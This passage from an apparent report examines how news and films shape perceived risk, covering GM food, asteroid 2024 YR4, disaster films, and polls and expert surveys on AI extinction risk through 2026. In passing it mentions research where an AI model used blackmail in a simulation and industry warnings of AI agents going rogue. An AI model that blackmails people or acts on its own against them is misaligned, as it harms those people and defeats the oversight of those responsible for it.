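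After the surge in coverage, people no longer feared modified food much, but they still saw less reason to eat it than before. A researcher who arrived then and asked only about risk would have concluded that the coverage had no lasting effect. Frewer and colleagues describe the loss of perceived benefit as apparently permanent, but one follow-up period is weak evidence for that. They also had no comparison group, because nearly everyone in Britain was exposed to the coverage. Their study measured perceived risk rather than estimates of frequency, and nobody had a count of injuries from modified food that could show whether people overestimated them.

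Frewer and colleagues took their results as support for Kasperson and colleagues' social amplification of risk framework, which they thought worked best for hazards that appear new and arrive in a crisis. A report for Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE (2001), concluded that the framework raises useful questions but fails to explain how such varied media affect audiences who are "sophisticated users" of them. One well-documented episode is not enough to settle whether the framework can explain these effects.

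The surge in British coverage was hostile, so it cannot show what balanced coverage does. Biotechnology as a whole is a better test of Mazur's hypothesis, because newspapers have covered its medical and agricultural uses heavily but in different tones. Gutteling compared media content with public reactions to biotechnology in a single study, and the data did not support the hypothesis. Marks (2007) notes in *Mass media framing of biotechnology* that medical biotechnology has had plenty of coverage and a good reputation, and that public attitudes seem to have matched the tone of the news.

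Japanese surveys from 2018 and 2019 also suggest that the content of coverage matters. In November 2018, between the two surveys, news broke that a Chinese scientist had produced gene-edited twins. *Increased awareness and decreased acceptance of genome-editing technology* found that in 2018, people who had seen coverage of medical uses were 26.2 percentage points more likely to have a favourable impression of gene editing. In 2019, the difference was 13.5 points. People who had seen coverage of editing human embryos were 12.0 points more likely to have an unfavourable impression in 2018, and 29.0 points more likely in 2019. Supporters of medical research may read more about it, which would produce some of the difference in favourable impressions even if the coverage had no effect.

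The tone of coverage doesn't fully explain public attitudes either. *The state of the 'GMO' debate* cites an analysis by Stephen Morse of newspapers around the world, which found that coverage of modified crops between 1996 and 2013 was mildly positive, yet much of the public remained sceptical. Nanotechnology, by contrast, has received little coverage, most of it about progress, and the 2010 review *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* found no evidence that the news was driving debate about it. Mazur would expect this of a technology that newspapers mostly ignore, but so would people who disagree with him, so the finding does little to support his view.

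Anders af Wåhlberg and Lennart Sjöberg were more sceptical of media effects in general. In a 2000 review of the research, they argued that news is often less biased than people assume, and that the media are probably not a strong cause of perceived risk, even for heavy users. They accepted that coverage could influence people through availability, but thought it would mainly affect beliefs about society, in line with the impersonal impact hypothesis. They also warned against assuming that people change their behaviour when their perception of risk changes.

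Most of the research available to the review compared people who followed different amounts of news. Studies with better designs came later, and two of them, on Italian television and American flood insurance, found effects on concern and behaviour that are hard to dismiss. There is still little evidence that coverage strongly affects numerical estimates, so the review's caution on that point remains fair. Its conclusion is less useful for technologies that people know only from the news, because it covers risks of every kind.

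### An asteroid with published odds

Asteroid 2024 YR4 is a rare case of an unprecedented threat whose official probability changed in public. A telescope in Chile detected it on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. They thought it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. An asteroid of that size hits the Earth once every few thousand years on average, and none is known to have struck a city.

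On 27 January 2025, NASA's estimate of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1 per cent, the level at which an international network of observatories issues a warning. The estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, and news outlets around the world reported on a possible "city killer". It fell to 1.5 per cent the next day, 0.28 per cent on 20 February and 0.004 per cent on 24 February.

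Nobody had to make a mistake for this to happen. Early observations leave a long strip of space in which the asteroid might be when it reaches the Earth's orbit. If every position along the strip is equally likely, then roughly

chance of impact = width of the Earth ÷ length of the strip

The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so a strip of possible asteroid positions 1.27 million kilometres long gives a 1 per cent chance of impact. If new observations shorten the strip to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent, although the asteroid has not changed course. If a further observation then leaves the Earth outside the strip, the chance drops to almost nothing.

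A good estimate should often behave like this. If an asteroid has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, and q is the chance that its estimate climbs to 3.1 per cent before falling to zero, then

0.01 = q × 0.031

so q is about 0.32. Nearly a third of asteroids that reach 1 per cent should go on to 3.1 per cent, and 97 per cent of those should then miss. Someone who saw the estimate triple within three weeks and expected it to keep rising had misunderstood it, and so had someone who concluded in March that the astronomers had been crying wolf.

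The asteroid also shows how coverage could leave people with a wrong number even if every report is accurate. A reader who saw the 3.1 per cent figure on 18 February and then stopped following the story would have had an estimate that was far too high a week later. Whether many people did this depends on whether the all-clear got as much attention as the alarm. A pollster could have found out by asking the same people for the odds in January, at the peak and in March, and comparing their answers with the published odds, a benchmark that hardly any other catastrophic risk has.

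Later observations with the James Webb Space Telescope put the asteroid's width at about 60 metres. They also raised the estimated chance that it would hit the Moon in 2032 to about 4 per cent by June 2025. This increase did not mean that the danger to the Earth had returned.

An earlier asteroid, Apophis, received much less attention, although it is several times wider. In December 2004 the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in 2029 reached 2.7 per cent. The Indian Ocean tsunami had struck the day before and filled the news. Within hours, astronomers also found older images that ruled out the 2029 impact, so the story might have been short-lived anyway. Still, people's awareness of the two asteroids probably depended more on what else was happening than on the size of the threat.

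### What disaster films do to viewers

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people must have felt nuclear war was more likely after seeing a film about it. The broadcast of *The Day After* on American television on 20 November 1983 was close to a test of this idea. Around 100 million people watched the film, in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the survivors die slowly of radiation sickness. Commentators on both sides of the nuclear debate expected it to turn the public against nuclear weapons.

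William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast of *The Day After*. *Before and After "The Day After"*, published in 1986, reported that political opinions had hardly changed, a result its subtitle calls "unexpected". Perhaps viewers already believed most of what the film showed, after nearly four decades of living with nuclear weapons. Opinions about arms control are also a poor measure of how likely people think war is, since someone who becomes more afraid of war may conclude that their country needs more missiles.

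In the 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on a new ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans before and after its release and found that those who had seen it were more worried about global warming than those who had not, and thought several of its possible effects more likely. He detected no change in the country as a whole, because only about one adult in ten had seen the film. Viewers may also have been more worried to begin with, and statistical controls for age or politics can remove only part of that difference.

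For *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British cinema-goers before and after they watched the climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*. They report that viewers came out more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, but thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely. A survey that asked only how worried people were would have suggested that the film had made them expect disaster.

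The fall in estimates makes some sense if people judge the likelihood of an unfamiliar event by how easily they can imagine how it could happen. Viewers may have had only a vague idea that the climate could change abruptly until the film gave them a detailed scenario, with New York freezing over within days, that they found hard to believe. Lowe and colleagues also report that viewers had trouble telling the real science from the fiction, so some may have dismissed both.

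A film can also lead people who never see it to read more about its subject. In *No Fracking Way*, Vasi, Walker and colleagues studied *Gasland*, a documentary critical of hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting gas and oil from rock. They found that the film increased online searches, social media discussion and newspaper coverage about fracking.

### Are unprecedented catastrophes neglected?

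Some writers think the problem is that people underestimate catastrophic risks, not that coverage makes people overestimate them. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who judge by what they can recall will underestimate the risk of human extinction, because nobody can recall one. People seem to treat the worst disaster they remember as an upper limit, when they should treat small disasters as a hint that larger ones are possible. His example comes from research on floods. Dams and levees prevent frequent small floods, so people feel safe and build on the flood plain, and the rare flood that gets past the defences does more damage than before.

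The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the same problem "the tragedy of the uncommons" in a 2016 article of that name. Familiar crises provoke strong reactions, sometimes stronger than experts think wise, as the Fukushima accident did in countries that gave up nuclear power. But Wiener expects experts to be more concerned than the public about extremely rare catastrophes. One reason is that people have no such event to recall. Wiener also argues that people care less about each victim as the number of victims grows ("mass numbing"), and that the law is a weak deterrent because a catastrophe could destroy the courts that would punish those responsible. Societies usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it a few times, but they cannot learn that way from a disaster that would end them. Wiener considers this the best argument for acting in advance.

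Two findings support part of this. In the experiments where people drew from decks, they neglected rare losses they had not seen, and flood insurance declines in the years after a flood. But both findings concern recurring events, and applying them to extinction requires a further inference.

Direct evidence that people underestimate the probability of unprecedented catastrophes is much weaker. College graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent in one question format and 1 in 15 million in another. The first answer was higher than the superforecasters' and gives no sign of neglect. The second could reflect extreme neglect or confusion about very small numbers. Wiener's claim about concern may still be right, because a person can answer 5 per cent and then not think about extinction for a year. Mass numbing and weak deterrence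 would also lead to neglect even if everyone's estimates were right.

If people do neglect such risks, news and fiction could help by supplying the examples that experience cannot. A viewer who had never considered an asteroid impact might raise their estimate from zero to 1 in 10,000 and be closer to the truth. But stories persuade through detail, and every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983. They asked one group to estimate the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people within the year, and another group to estimate the probability of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood. The typical answers were 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together, although the combination cannot happen without the flood.

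The plot of a disaster film depends on a long series of events. If it needs five things to go wrong, and each has a 60 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole plot has a chance of 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. The viewer sees all five happen, and if she remembers each step as likely but doesn't multiply the chances, she may think the whole plot is more likely than not.

Fiction also favours some catastrophes over others. Nick Bostrom called this "good-story bias" in a 2002 paper on existential risks, and observed that films rarely show humanity going extinct without warning and leaving no successor. Such a plot has no role for a hero. A viewer could therefore overestimate the risk of disasters that make good films while overlooking others.

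## News coverage of AI and public fear of catastrophe

People's beliefs about AI catastrophe must come from what they read, watch and hear, or from using AI themselves. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, found that Americans' main sources of information about AI included social media, traditional news and science communicators. A count of news articles therefore covers only part of what people see or hear about AI.

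### What the news says about AI

From 2022 to 2024, news about the harms of AI mostly covered issues such as jobs, fraud and propaganda. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 31,252 English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to find the 12,385 articles that described a harm from AI, and then to sort the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. On a sample of 300 harms, the model's sorting closely matched the researchers' own.

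The table gives the results for the American articles. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one article can describe several harms.

| Kind of harm | Share of American articles about AI's harms |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.4% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 20.1% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |
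| Privacy and security | 14.4% |
| Overreliance and loss of autonomy | 9.2% |

The study gives no separate figure for catastrophe because its categories group catastrophic harms with others. System safety covers fears that AI will pursue its own goals against humanity, but also chatbots that make mistakes and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. A story about someone using AI to build a weapon counts as malicious use. Across the six countries, 2,366 articles described a system safety harm, which is 19 per cent of the articles about harm and 7.6 per cent of all the AI articles collected. Coverage of AI turning on people therefore made up at most 7.6 per cent of the AI articles.

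Unlike coverage of causes of death, AI news in these years doesn't show a preference for the most dramatic harm. It may still have given catastrophe too much or too little space, but an overrepresentation ratio can't show which.

Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only 17.5 per cent of the articles on their filtered list, partly because of paywalls. Their keywords included "virtual reality" and "self-driving car", which probably brought in many articles unrelated to advanced AI. Their sample also ends almost two years before the surge of warnings in September 2026.

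Some coverage of AI has been favourable. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 news articles, research press releases, videos and Reddit posts about the use of language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. The tone was generally positive and became more so. Discussion of risks was thin and mostly concerned inaccurate information, and there was little of it in TikTok videos or Reddit posts. Few readers would expect an article about medical chatbots to warn of extinction, but such articles are part of what the public hears about AI.

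### Three years of one question

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. It has repeated the question since, and the table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned each time. The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

| Source | Date of survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
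|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| MarketingProfs | 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| YouGov | June 2025 | 43% |
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by 10 points and then recovered, but Americans were no more concerned in April 2026 than they had been three years earlier. The fall is too large to be sampling error, since even the 2026 survey of 1,099 people had a margin of error of only 3.8 points. Allaham and colleagues cite several studies that found a sharp increase in AI coverage in recent years. If the volume of coverage alone drove concern, as Mazur's hypothesis implies, a steady increase in coverage should have steadily raised concern. A proper test would need counts of AI stories for the same months as the polls.

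British opinion seems to have moved faster in 2023. YouGov had been asking Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and in 2016 only 5 per cent chose robots or AI. YouGov (2023) reported a sudden 10-point rise after senior figures in the field endorsed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The company was not surprised by the rise, given the headlines. The headlines may explain it, but ChatGPT was also spreading at the time, and using it may have worried some people.

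People with first-hand experience of AI do not seem less worried about it. In a 2023 survey, YouGov found that 63 per cent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. In late 2024, the figure was 49 per cent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 13 points above the average. These people may also read more about AI, so experience alone may not explain the difference. Using a chatbot is also a poor substitute for the kind of experience that seems to protect people's beliefs about crime in their own street, because someone can use one every day for years without learning how likely a catastrophe is.

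Extinction is also far from the most common worry about AI. In the April 2026 survey, 81 per cent of respondents were concerned about misleading fake video and audio, and 76 per cent about AI replacing human jobs. YouGov asked about 15 such harms, and even the lowest figure, for the reinforcement of society's biases, was 65 per cent.

### Why only liberals became more worried

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, shows that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent. Among conservatives, the share went from 45 to 44 per cent.

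Concern rose by 19 points in one group and didn't rise in the other, which suggests that news about AI didn't affect liberals and conservatives in the same way. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 300 liberals and 300 conservatives in the survey, the margin of error for the gap between them would be about 8 points, and the gap was 17.

The evidence from 2022 to 2024 counts against the explanation that liberals and conservatives differed because they saw different news. Allaham and colleagues found that when right-leaning American outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, they concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilisation. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about chatbots with crude safeguards that are easy to break. If coverage explained the difference, readers of the right-leaning outlets should have become more frightened than readers of the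 left-leaning ones. However, Allaham and colleagues give examples rather than counts, and the outlets may have changed their approach since 2024, so this doesn't rule the explanation out.

Politics may have affected how people interpreted the same news. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45 per cent of Republicans, and that attitudes have since shifted along party lines. After the presidency changed hands in January 2025, some Democrats may have lost confidence in AI, as they did in air safety, because they no longer trusted the people overseeing it.

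The partisan split seems fairly recent. Using data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 54 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans chose "concerned" to describe how they felt about advances in AI. By 18–21 September, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. These questions are too different for a strict comparison, but the timing would be consistent with Democrats having responded to the September warnings while most Republicans did not.

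A large change in one group can look small in a national average. If liberals are 30 per cent of adults and nobody else changed their mind, a 19-point rise among liberals would raise the national figure by 0.3 × 19, or 5.7 points. Someone who saw only the national figure might conclude that the news had made the whole country slightly more worried.

### Concerned about what?

Poll results on AI and extinction also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on 30 September, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned, far more than in any of YouGov's surveys. The table compares its wording with three others.

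| Source | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov, April 2026 | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% |
| YouGov, 2023 | AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| YouGov | Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |

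Quinnipiac University asked about something that "could potentially" threaten survival, which is true of anything with a probability above zero. YouGov asked about AI actually causing the end of the human race. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18 per cent chose it in April 2026, while about 98 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents said whether they were concerned. Excluding the unsure raises YouGov's figure to about 54 per cent, so the "not sure" answers account for roughly a third of the gap between the two polls. The rest could be due to the wording, the news between April and September, or both.

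Respondents can interpret a question about concern in two ways. Some may report how worried they are, taking into account how unlikely they think the event is. Others may report how bad the event would be, in which case "very concerned" is a sensible answer to any question about human extinction.

Surveys that ask people to rate the likelihood of extinction in words don't produce a frequency estimate. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 70 per cent of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62 per cent thought so of an act of God, 44 per cent of AI, and 25 per cent of an alien invasion. The alien figure suggests that many respondents used "somewhat likely" to mean "possible", and presumably some did so when answering about AI. When Rethink Priorities asked for numbers, the most common answer was about 1 per cent.

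Forty-one per cent worried about "a technology" ending humanity, 4 points fewer than worried about AI. The share for "a technology" should be at least as large, because the term covers AI as well as other threats such as nuclear weapons. The surveys had different samples, so the gap could be chance. It could also be the effect that Tversky and Kahneman found when people rated a flood caused by an earthquake as more likely than a flood.

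News reports also differ in how they describe polls about AI risk. In mid-September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents in a poll saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) apparently describes the same poll in terms of fear. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, covers a Politico poll that is probably also the same one. A person can see a moderate risk without being afraid, let alone terrified. Reading that most other people are frightened may itself give someone a reason to worry.

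### September 2026

Americans were turning against AI well before the warnings of September 2026. In a Quinnipiac University poll published in March, 55 per cent said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports an increase of 11 per cent since the previous April. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults in a Bentley University and Gallup survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. Gallup (2026) notes that this rise followed two years of improving attitudes and was largest among young adults. In August, Rutgers found that half of Americans were worried about AI and that the share who were angry about it had risen from 19 to 30 per cent since late 2024.

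In mid-September, people in the AI industry issued a series of public warnings about the technology, including the danger that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could go "rogue". News coverage and polls quickly followed. By 16 September, outlets were reporting the poll about AI destroying humanity. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted companies to slow development rather than stop it. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* introduced its results by referring to that week's warnings. Quinnipiac University's poll came out at the end of the month.

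In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73 per cent of respondents said they were concerned about human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. But the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 per cent, almost the same as the 55 per cent in March. If the September news had simply made people feel worse about AI, that share should have risen as well.

In YouGov's April survey, 46 per cent expected AI's effects on society to be negative, but only 28 per cent expected negative effects on their own lives. The more likely explanation is that people asked about daily life were thinking of work, shopping and customer service, which the warnings were not about. The gap could instead be another case of impersonal impact.

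The warnings did not fully determine what people feared, either. After weeks of news about out-of-control AI agents, 52 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous AI agents.

It is tempting to treat September 2026 as an experiment in which coverage surged and concern followed. But several things happened at once, so that

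change in concern = earlier trend + response to new evidence + response to repetition

and the polls measure only the total. Real incidents involving AI agents, and large gains in what AI could do, came in the same months as the coverage. A person who became more worried after learning about them may have been responding sensibly to evidence. The warnings were evidence too, since they came from people who knew the technology well, although some of those people may also benefit from making it sound powerful. Only the response to hearing the same thing again and again would count as distortion under the standard of uninformative coverage.

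The September warnings reached the whole United States within days, so there was also no comparison group like the one created when Italy switched to digital television region by region. Researchers could still have compared people who happened to follow the news that week with people who missed it because they were travelling or ill, or surveyed the same people before and after the warnings. The published polls mostly asked different people different questions.

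Pollsters make the problem worse because they tend to ask about a danger when it is in the news, so a series of polls will record the peaks of concern and miss many of the quieter months. All the September polls came within weeks of the warnings, so they cannot show whether the concern lasted. To find out whether fear of AI fades as British fear of genetically modified food did, pollsters would have to repeat the September questions word for word after coverage had died down, and ask about benefits as well as risks.

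### A packet of frightening articles

Experiments can separate the effect of reading from the effects of other events. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", affects public perceptions. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans without a background in computer science and gave them seven or eight pages to read about AI. Four groups read neutral explanations of language models or of the systems that recommend films and products, with more or less use of human terms. A fifth group read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet.

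The Doomsday packet contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about the warnings AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave when he left Google, and research by the AI company Anthropic in which a model used blackmail in a simulation. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. They had to pass a comprehension test, and 97 of the 100 people in the Doomsday group did.

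After reading the packet, the group rated AI's effect on society more negatively, with the average falling from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change). Their confidence in safety testing also fell, from 2.17 to 1.85, with a Bayes factor of 37. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers did not change, so the packet did not make them more pessimistic about every aspect of AI.

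The fear closest to catastrophe was loss of human control. Agreement that people might lose control of AI fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07, even after seven pages of warnings about this risk. Hou and colleagues call this result inconclusive. Agreement probably fell because they asked different questions before and after the warnings. Participants first judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and later judged stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI.

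The other groups answered the same two sets of questions, so they can serve as a comparison. Among those who read neutral explanations of language models, average agreement fell by about 0.35. Therefore

effect of the packet = −0.14 − (−0.35) = +0.21

which suggests that the Doomsday packet did make people more worried about losing control, by about a fifth of a point. Hou and colleagues did not test this difference, and it may be partly chance. The same comparison makes the other two effects larger, at about half a point each, because readers of the neutral explanations became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society and about safety testing.

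Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to readers' opinions. This is some evidence that an article's content matters more than its choice of verbs, at least after one sitting. It also fits the research on biotechnology, where attitudes were more closely related to what the coverage said than to how much of it there was.

The experiment bears less directly on fear of extinction than the packet's name suggests. Participants did not estimate how likely extinction was, so the results concern attitudes rather than frequency estimates. They answered immediately after reading and may have guessed what the researchers expected. People also rarely read three alarming articles in a row with a quiz after each, although someone who followed the news closely in September 2026 may have come close.

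### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives figures for what an audience thought before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

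Of about 180 people in the room, 89 gave two estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The 20-point rise in the median makes the change sound larger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent and 60–80 per cent, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers when ranked, so a few people moving up one range were enough to produce that rise. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer than before, 6 gave a lower one, and 54 did not change.

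People who had heard less about the subject changed their minds more.

| How much they had heard before | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence. The pattern in the other groups is clearer and is consistent with newcomers having more to learn. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers after about an hour on the subject, an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

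The audience was far from typical. People who go out on a weekday evening to hear about a book with that title are likely to be worried already, and their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk, even though the survey was anonymous. There was no control group, so nobody knows how the same people's answers would have changed after an hour-long talk on another subject. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

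Even if the talk changed people's minds, that isn't evidence of distortion. The audience heard arguments, some of them new to many people there, and people should change their estimates when they find an argument convincing. The same is true of the Doomsday packet, which told readers about real experiments. Distortion would be shown if merely repeating the same facts raised people's estimates further, but neither study tested this.

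## Whether experts are swayed by coverage

Expert opinion is a poor benchmark for public fear if experts take their estimates from the same headlines as everyone else. Medicine is a good field for checking this because physicians' estimates can be compared with death records. Christensen-Szalanski, Beck and colleagues (1983), in *Effects of expertise and experience on risk judgments*, asked 23 physicians and 93 undergraduates to judge the risks of several diseases. The physicians were substantially more accurate but still overestimated the risks, though in a different way from the students.

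Even after allowing for true death rates, Christensen-Szalanski and colleagues found that physicians gave higher estimates for diseases that medical journals covered more. This result did not hold in a more demanding analysis. The evidence on personal contact was clearer. Both physicians and students gave higher estimates for diseases they had encountered more often in other people. The researchers suggest that experts and non-experts may think alike but make different errors because they see different cases.

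A physician sees far more illness than a student does, but not a representative sample of it, so selection neglect could distort a physician's estimates even without media coverage. Suppose 1,000 people catch a disease, 20 of them are hospitalized, and one of those 20 dies. A hospital doctor who forgets about the other 980 will think the disease kills one person in 20, which is 50 times too high.

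The study included only 23 physicians, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of journal coverage. Such an effect would not necessarily be a bias, because a medical journal article may report that a disease has become more dangerous. In a later comparison, *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, Wright and colleagues found a smaller advantage for experts. Both experts and lay people overestimated the chance of dying from the conditions they judged and underestimated how much more likely some were than others.

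### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

There are no records against which to check AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk, but surveys taken before and after a surge in coverage can show whether those estimates changed. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and prominent scientists signed two widely publicised letters about the dangers of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the two sets of answers.

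| Probability that researchers gave | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 20.5% | 19.4% | 10% |
| The long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad" | 14% | 9% | 5% |

The two extinction questions had the same wording in both years, and the answers hardly changed. On the broader question about human-level AI, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The median answer to that question was also 5 per cent in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

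Different people answered each year. About 17 per cent of those invited took part in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023, when the survey expanded from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two venues gave much the same answers as the full sample, so the wider invitation probably didn't hide a change.

A median can stay the same even when many people change their minds. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 40 answer below 5 per cent, 20 answer exactly 5 and 40 answer above it. If alarming news led nine of the lowest 40 to answer 50 per cent, the median would still be 5, but the mean would rise by more than 4 points. The means are therefore more informative here, although only 149 people answered the first question in 2022. The margin of error for the change in that mean is nearly 4 points, so a modest rise could have gone undetected, but not a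 large one.

The researchers did take account of developments in AI. In 2022, their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023, the date was 2047. The forecast had moved 13 years in little more than a year, after moving one year between 2016 and 2022. Someone who expects such machines sooner could reasonably conclude that there is less time to make them safe. The stable extinction estimates might therefore reflect resistance to hype, or the researchers might not have considered how earlier arrival affects the risk.

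About 55 per cent of the researchers thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

The researchers also made an error that the public makes. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because losing control is one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet in both years, researchers asked about loss of control gave higher estimates than those asked about AI in general, and the gap in 2023 is too large to be due to chance. Tversky and Kahneman's participants made the same mistake about floods.

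### Four months of argument

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and subject experts exchanged arguments from June to October, with incentives to share their best ones. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. At the end, the median expert gave a 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. The two groups were about equally accurate on short-run questions.

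Superforecasters and experts were exposed to the same news, so general coverage cannot explain an eightfold gap between them. But experts read papers and talk to colleagues that superforecasters may never encounter, and these could influence them as newspapers influence other people. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so it cannot show how either group would have reacted to the headlines of 2023.

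Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, because nobody would soon find out whose forecasts for 2100 were right. If so, journalists may struggle to change an expert's estimate for the same reason other experts do, and this resistance to change doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more intensive attempt with 22 participants. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, and the concerned group spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but the concerned group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

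### Asking the same experts again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. It can ask the same people a question twice, which avoids the main weakness of the AI Impacts surveys. Panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares their first answers with those they gave nine months later, in April and May 2026.

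The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. If news coverage drove these opinions, the public's rating should have changed most, since they presumably have the least other information about AI. But the question was about the importance of AI rather than its danger, and the second survey ended four months before the warnings of September 2026.

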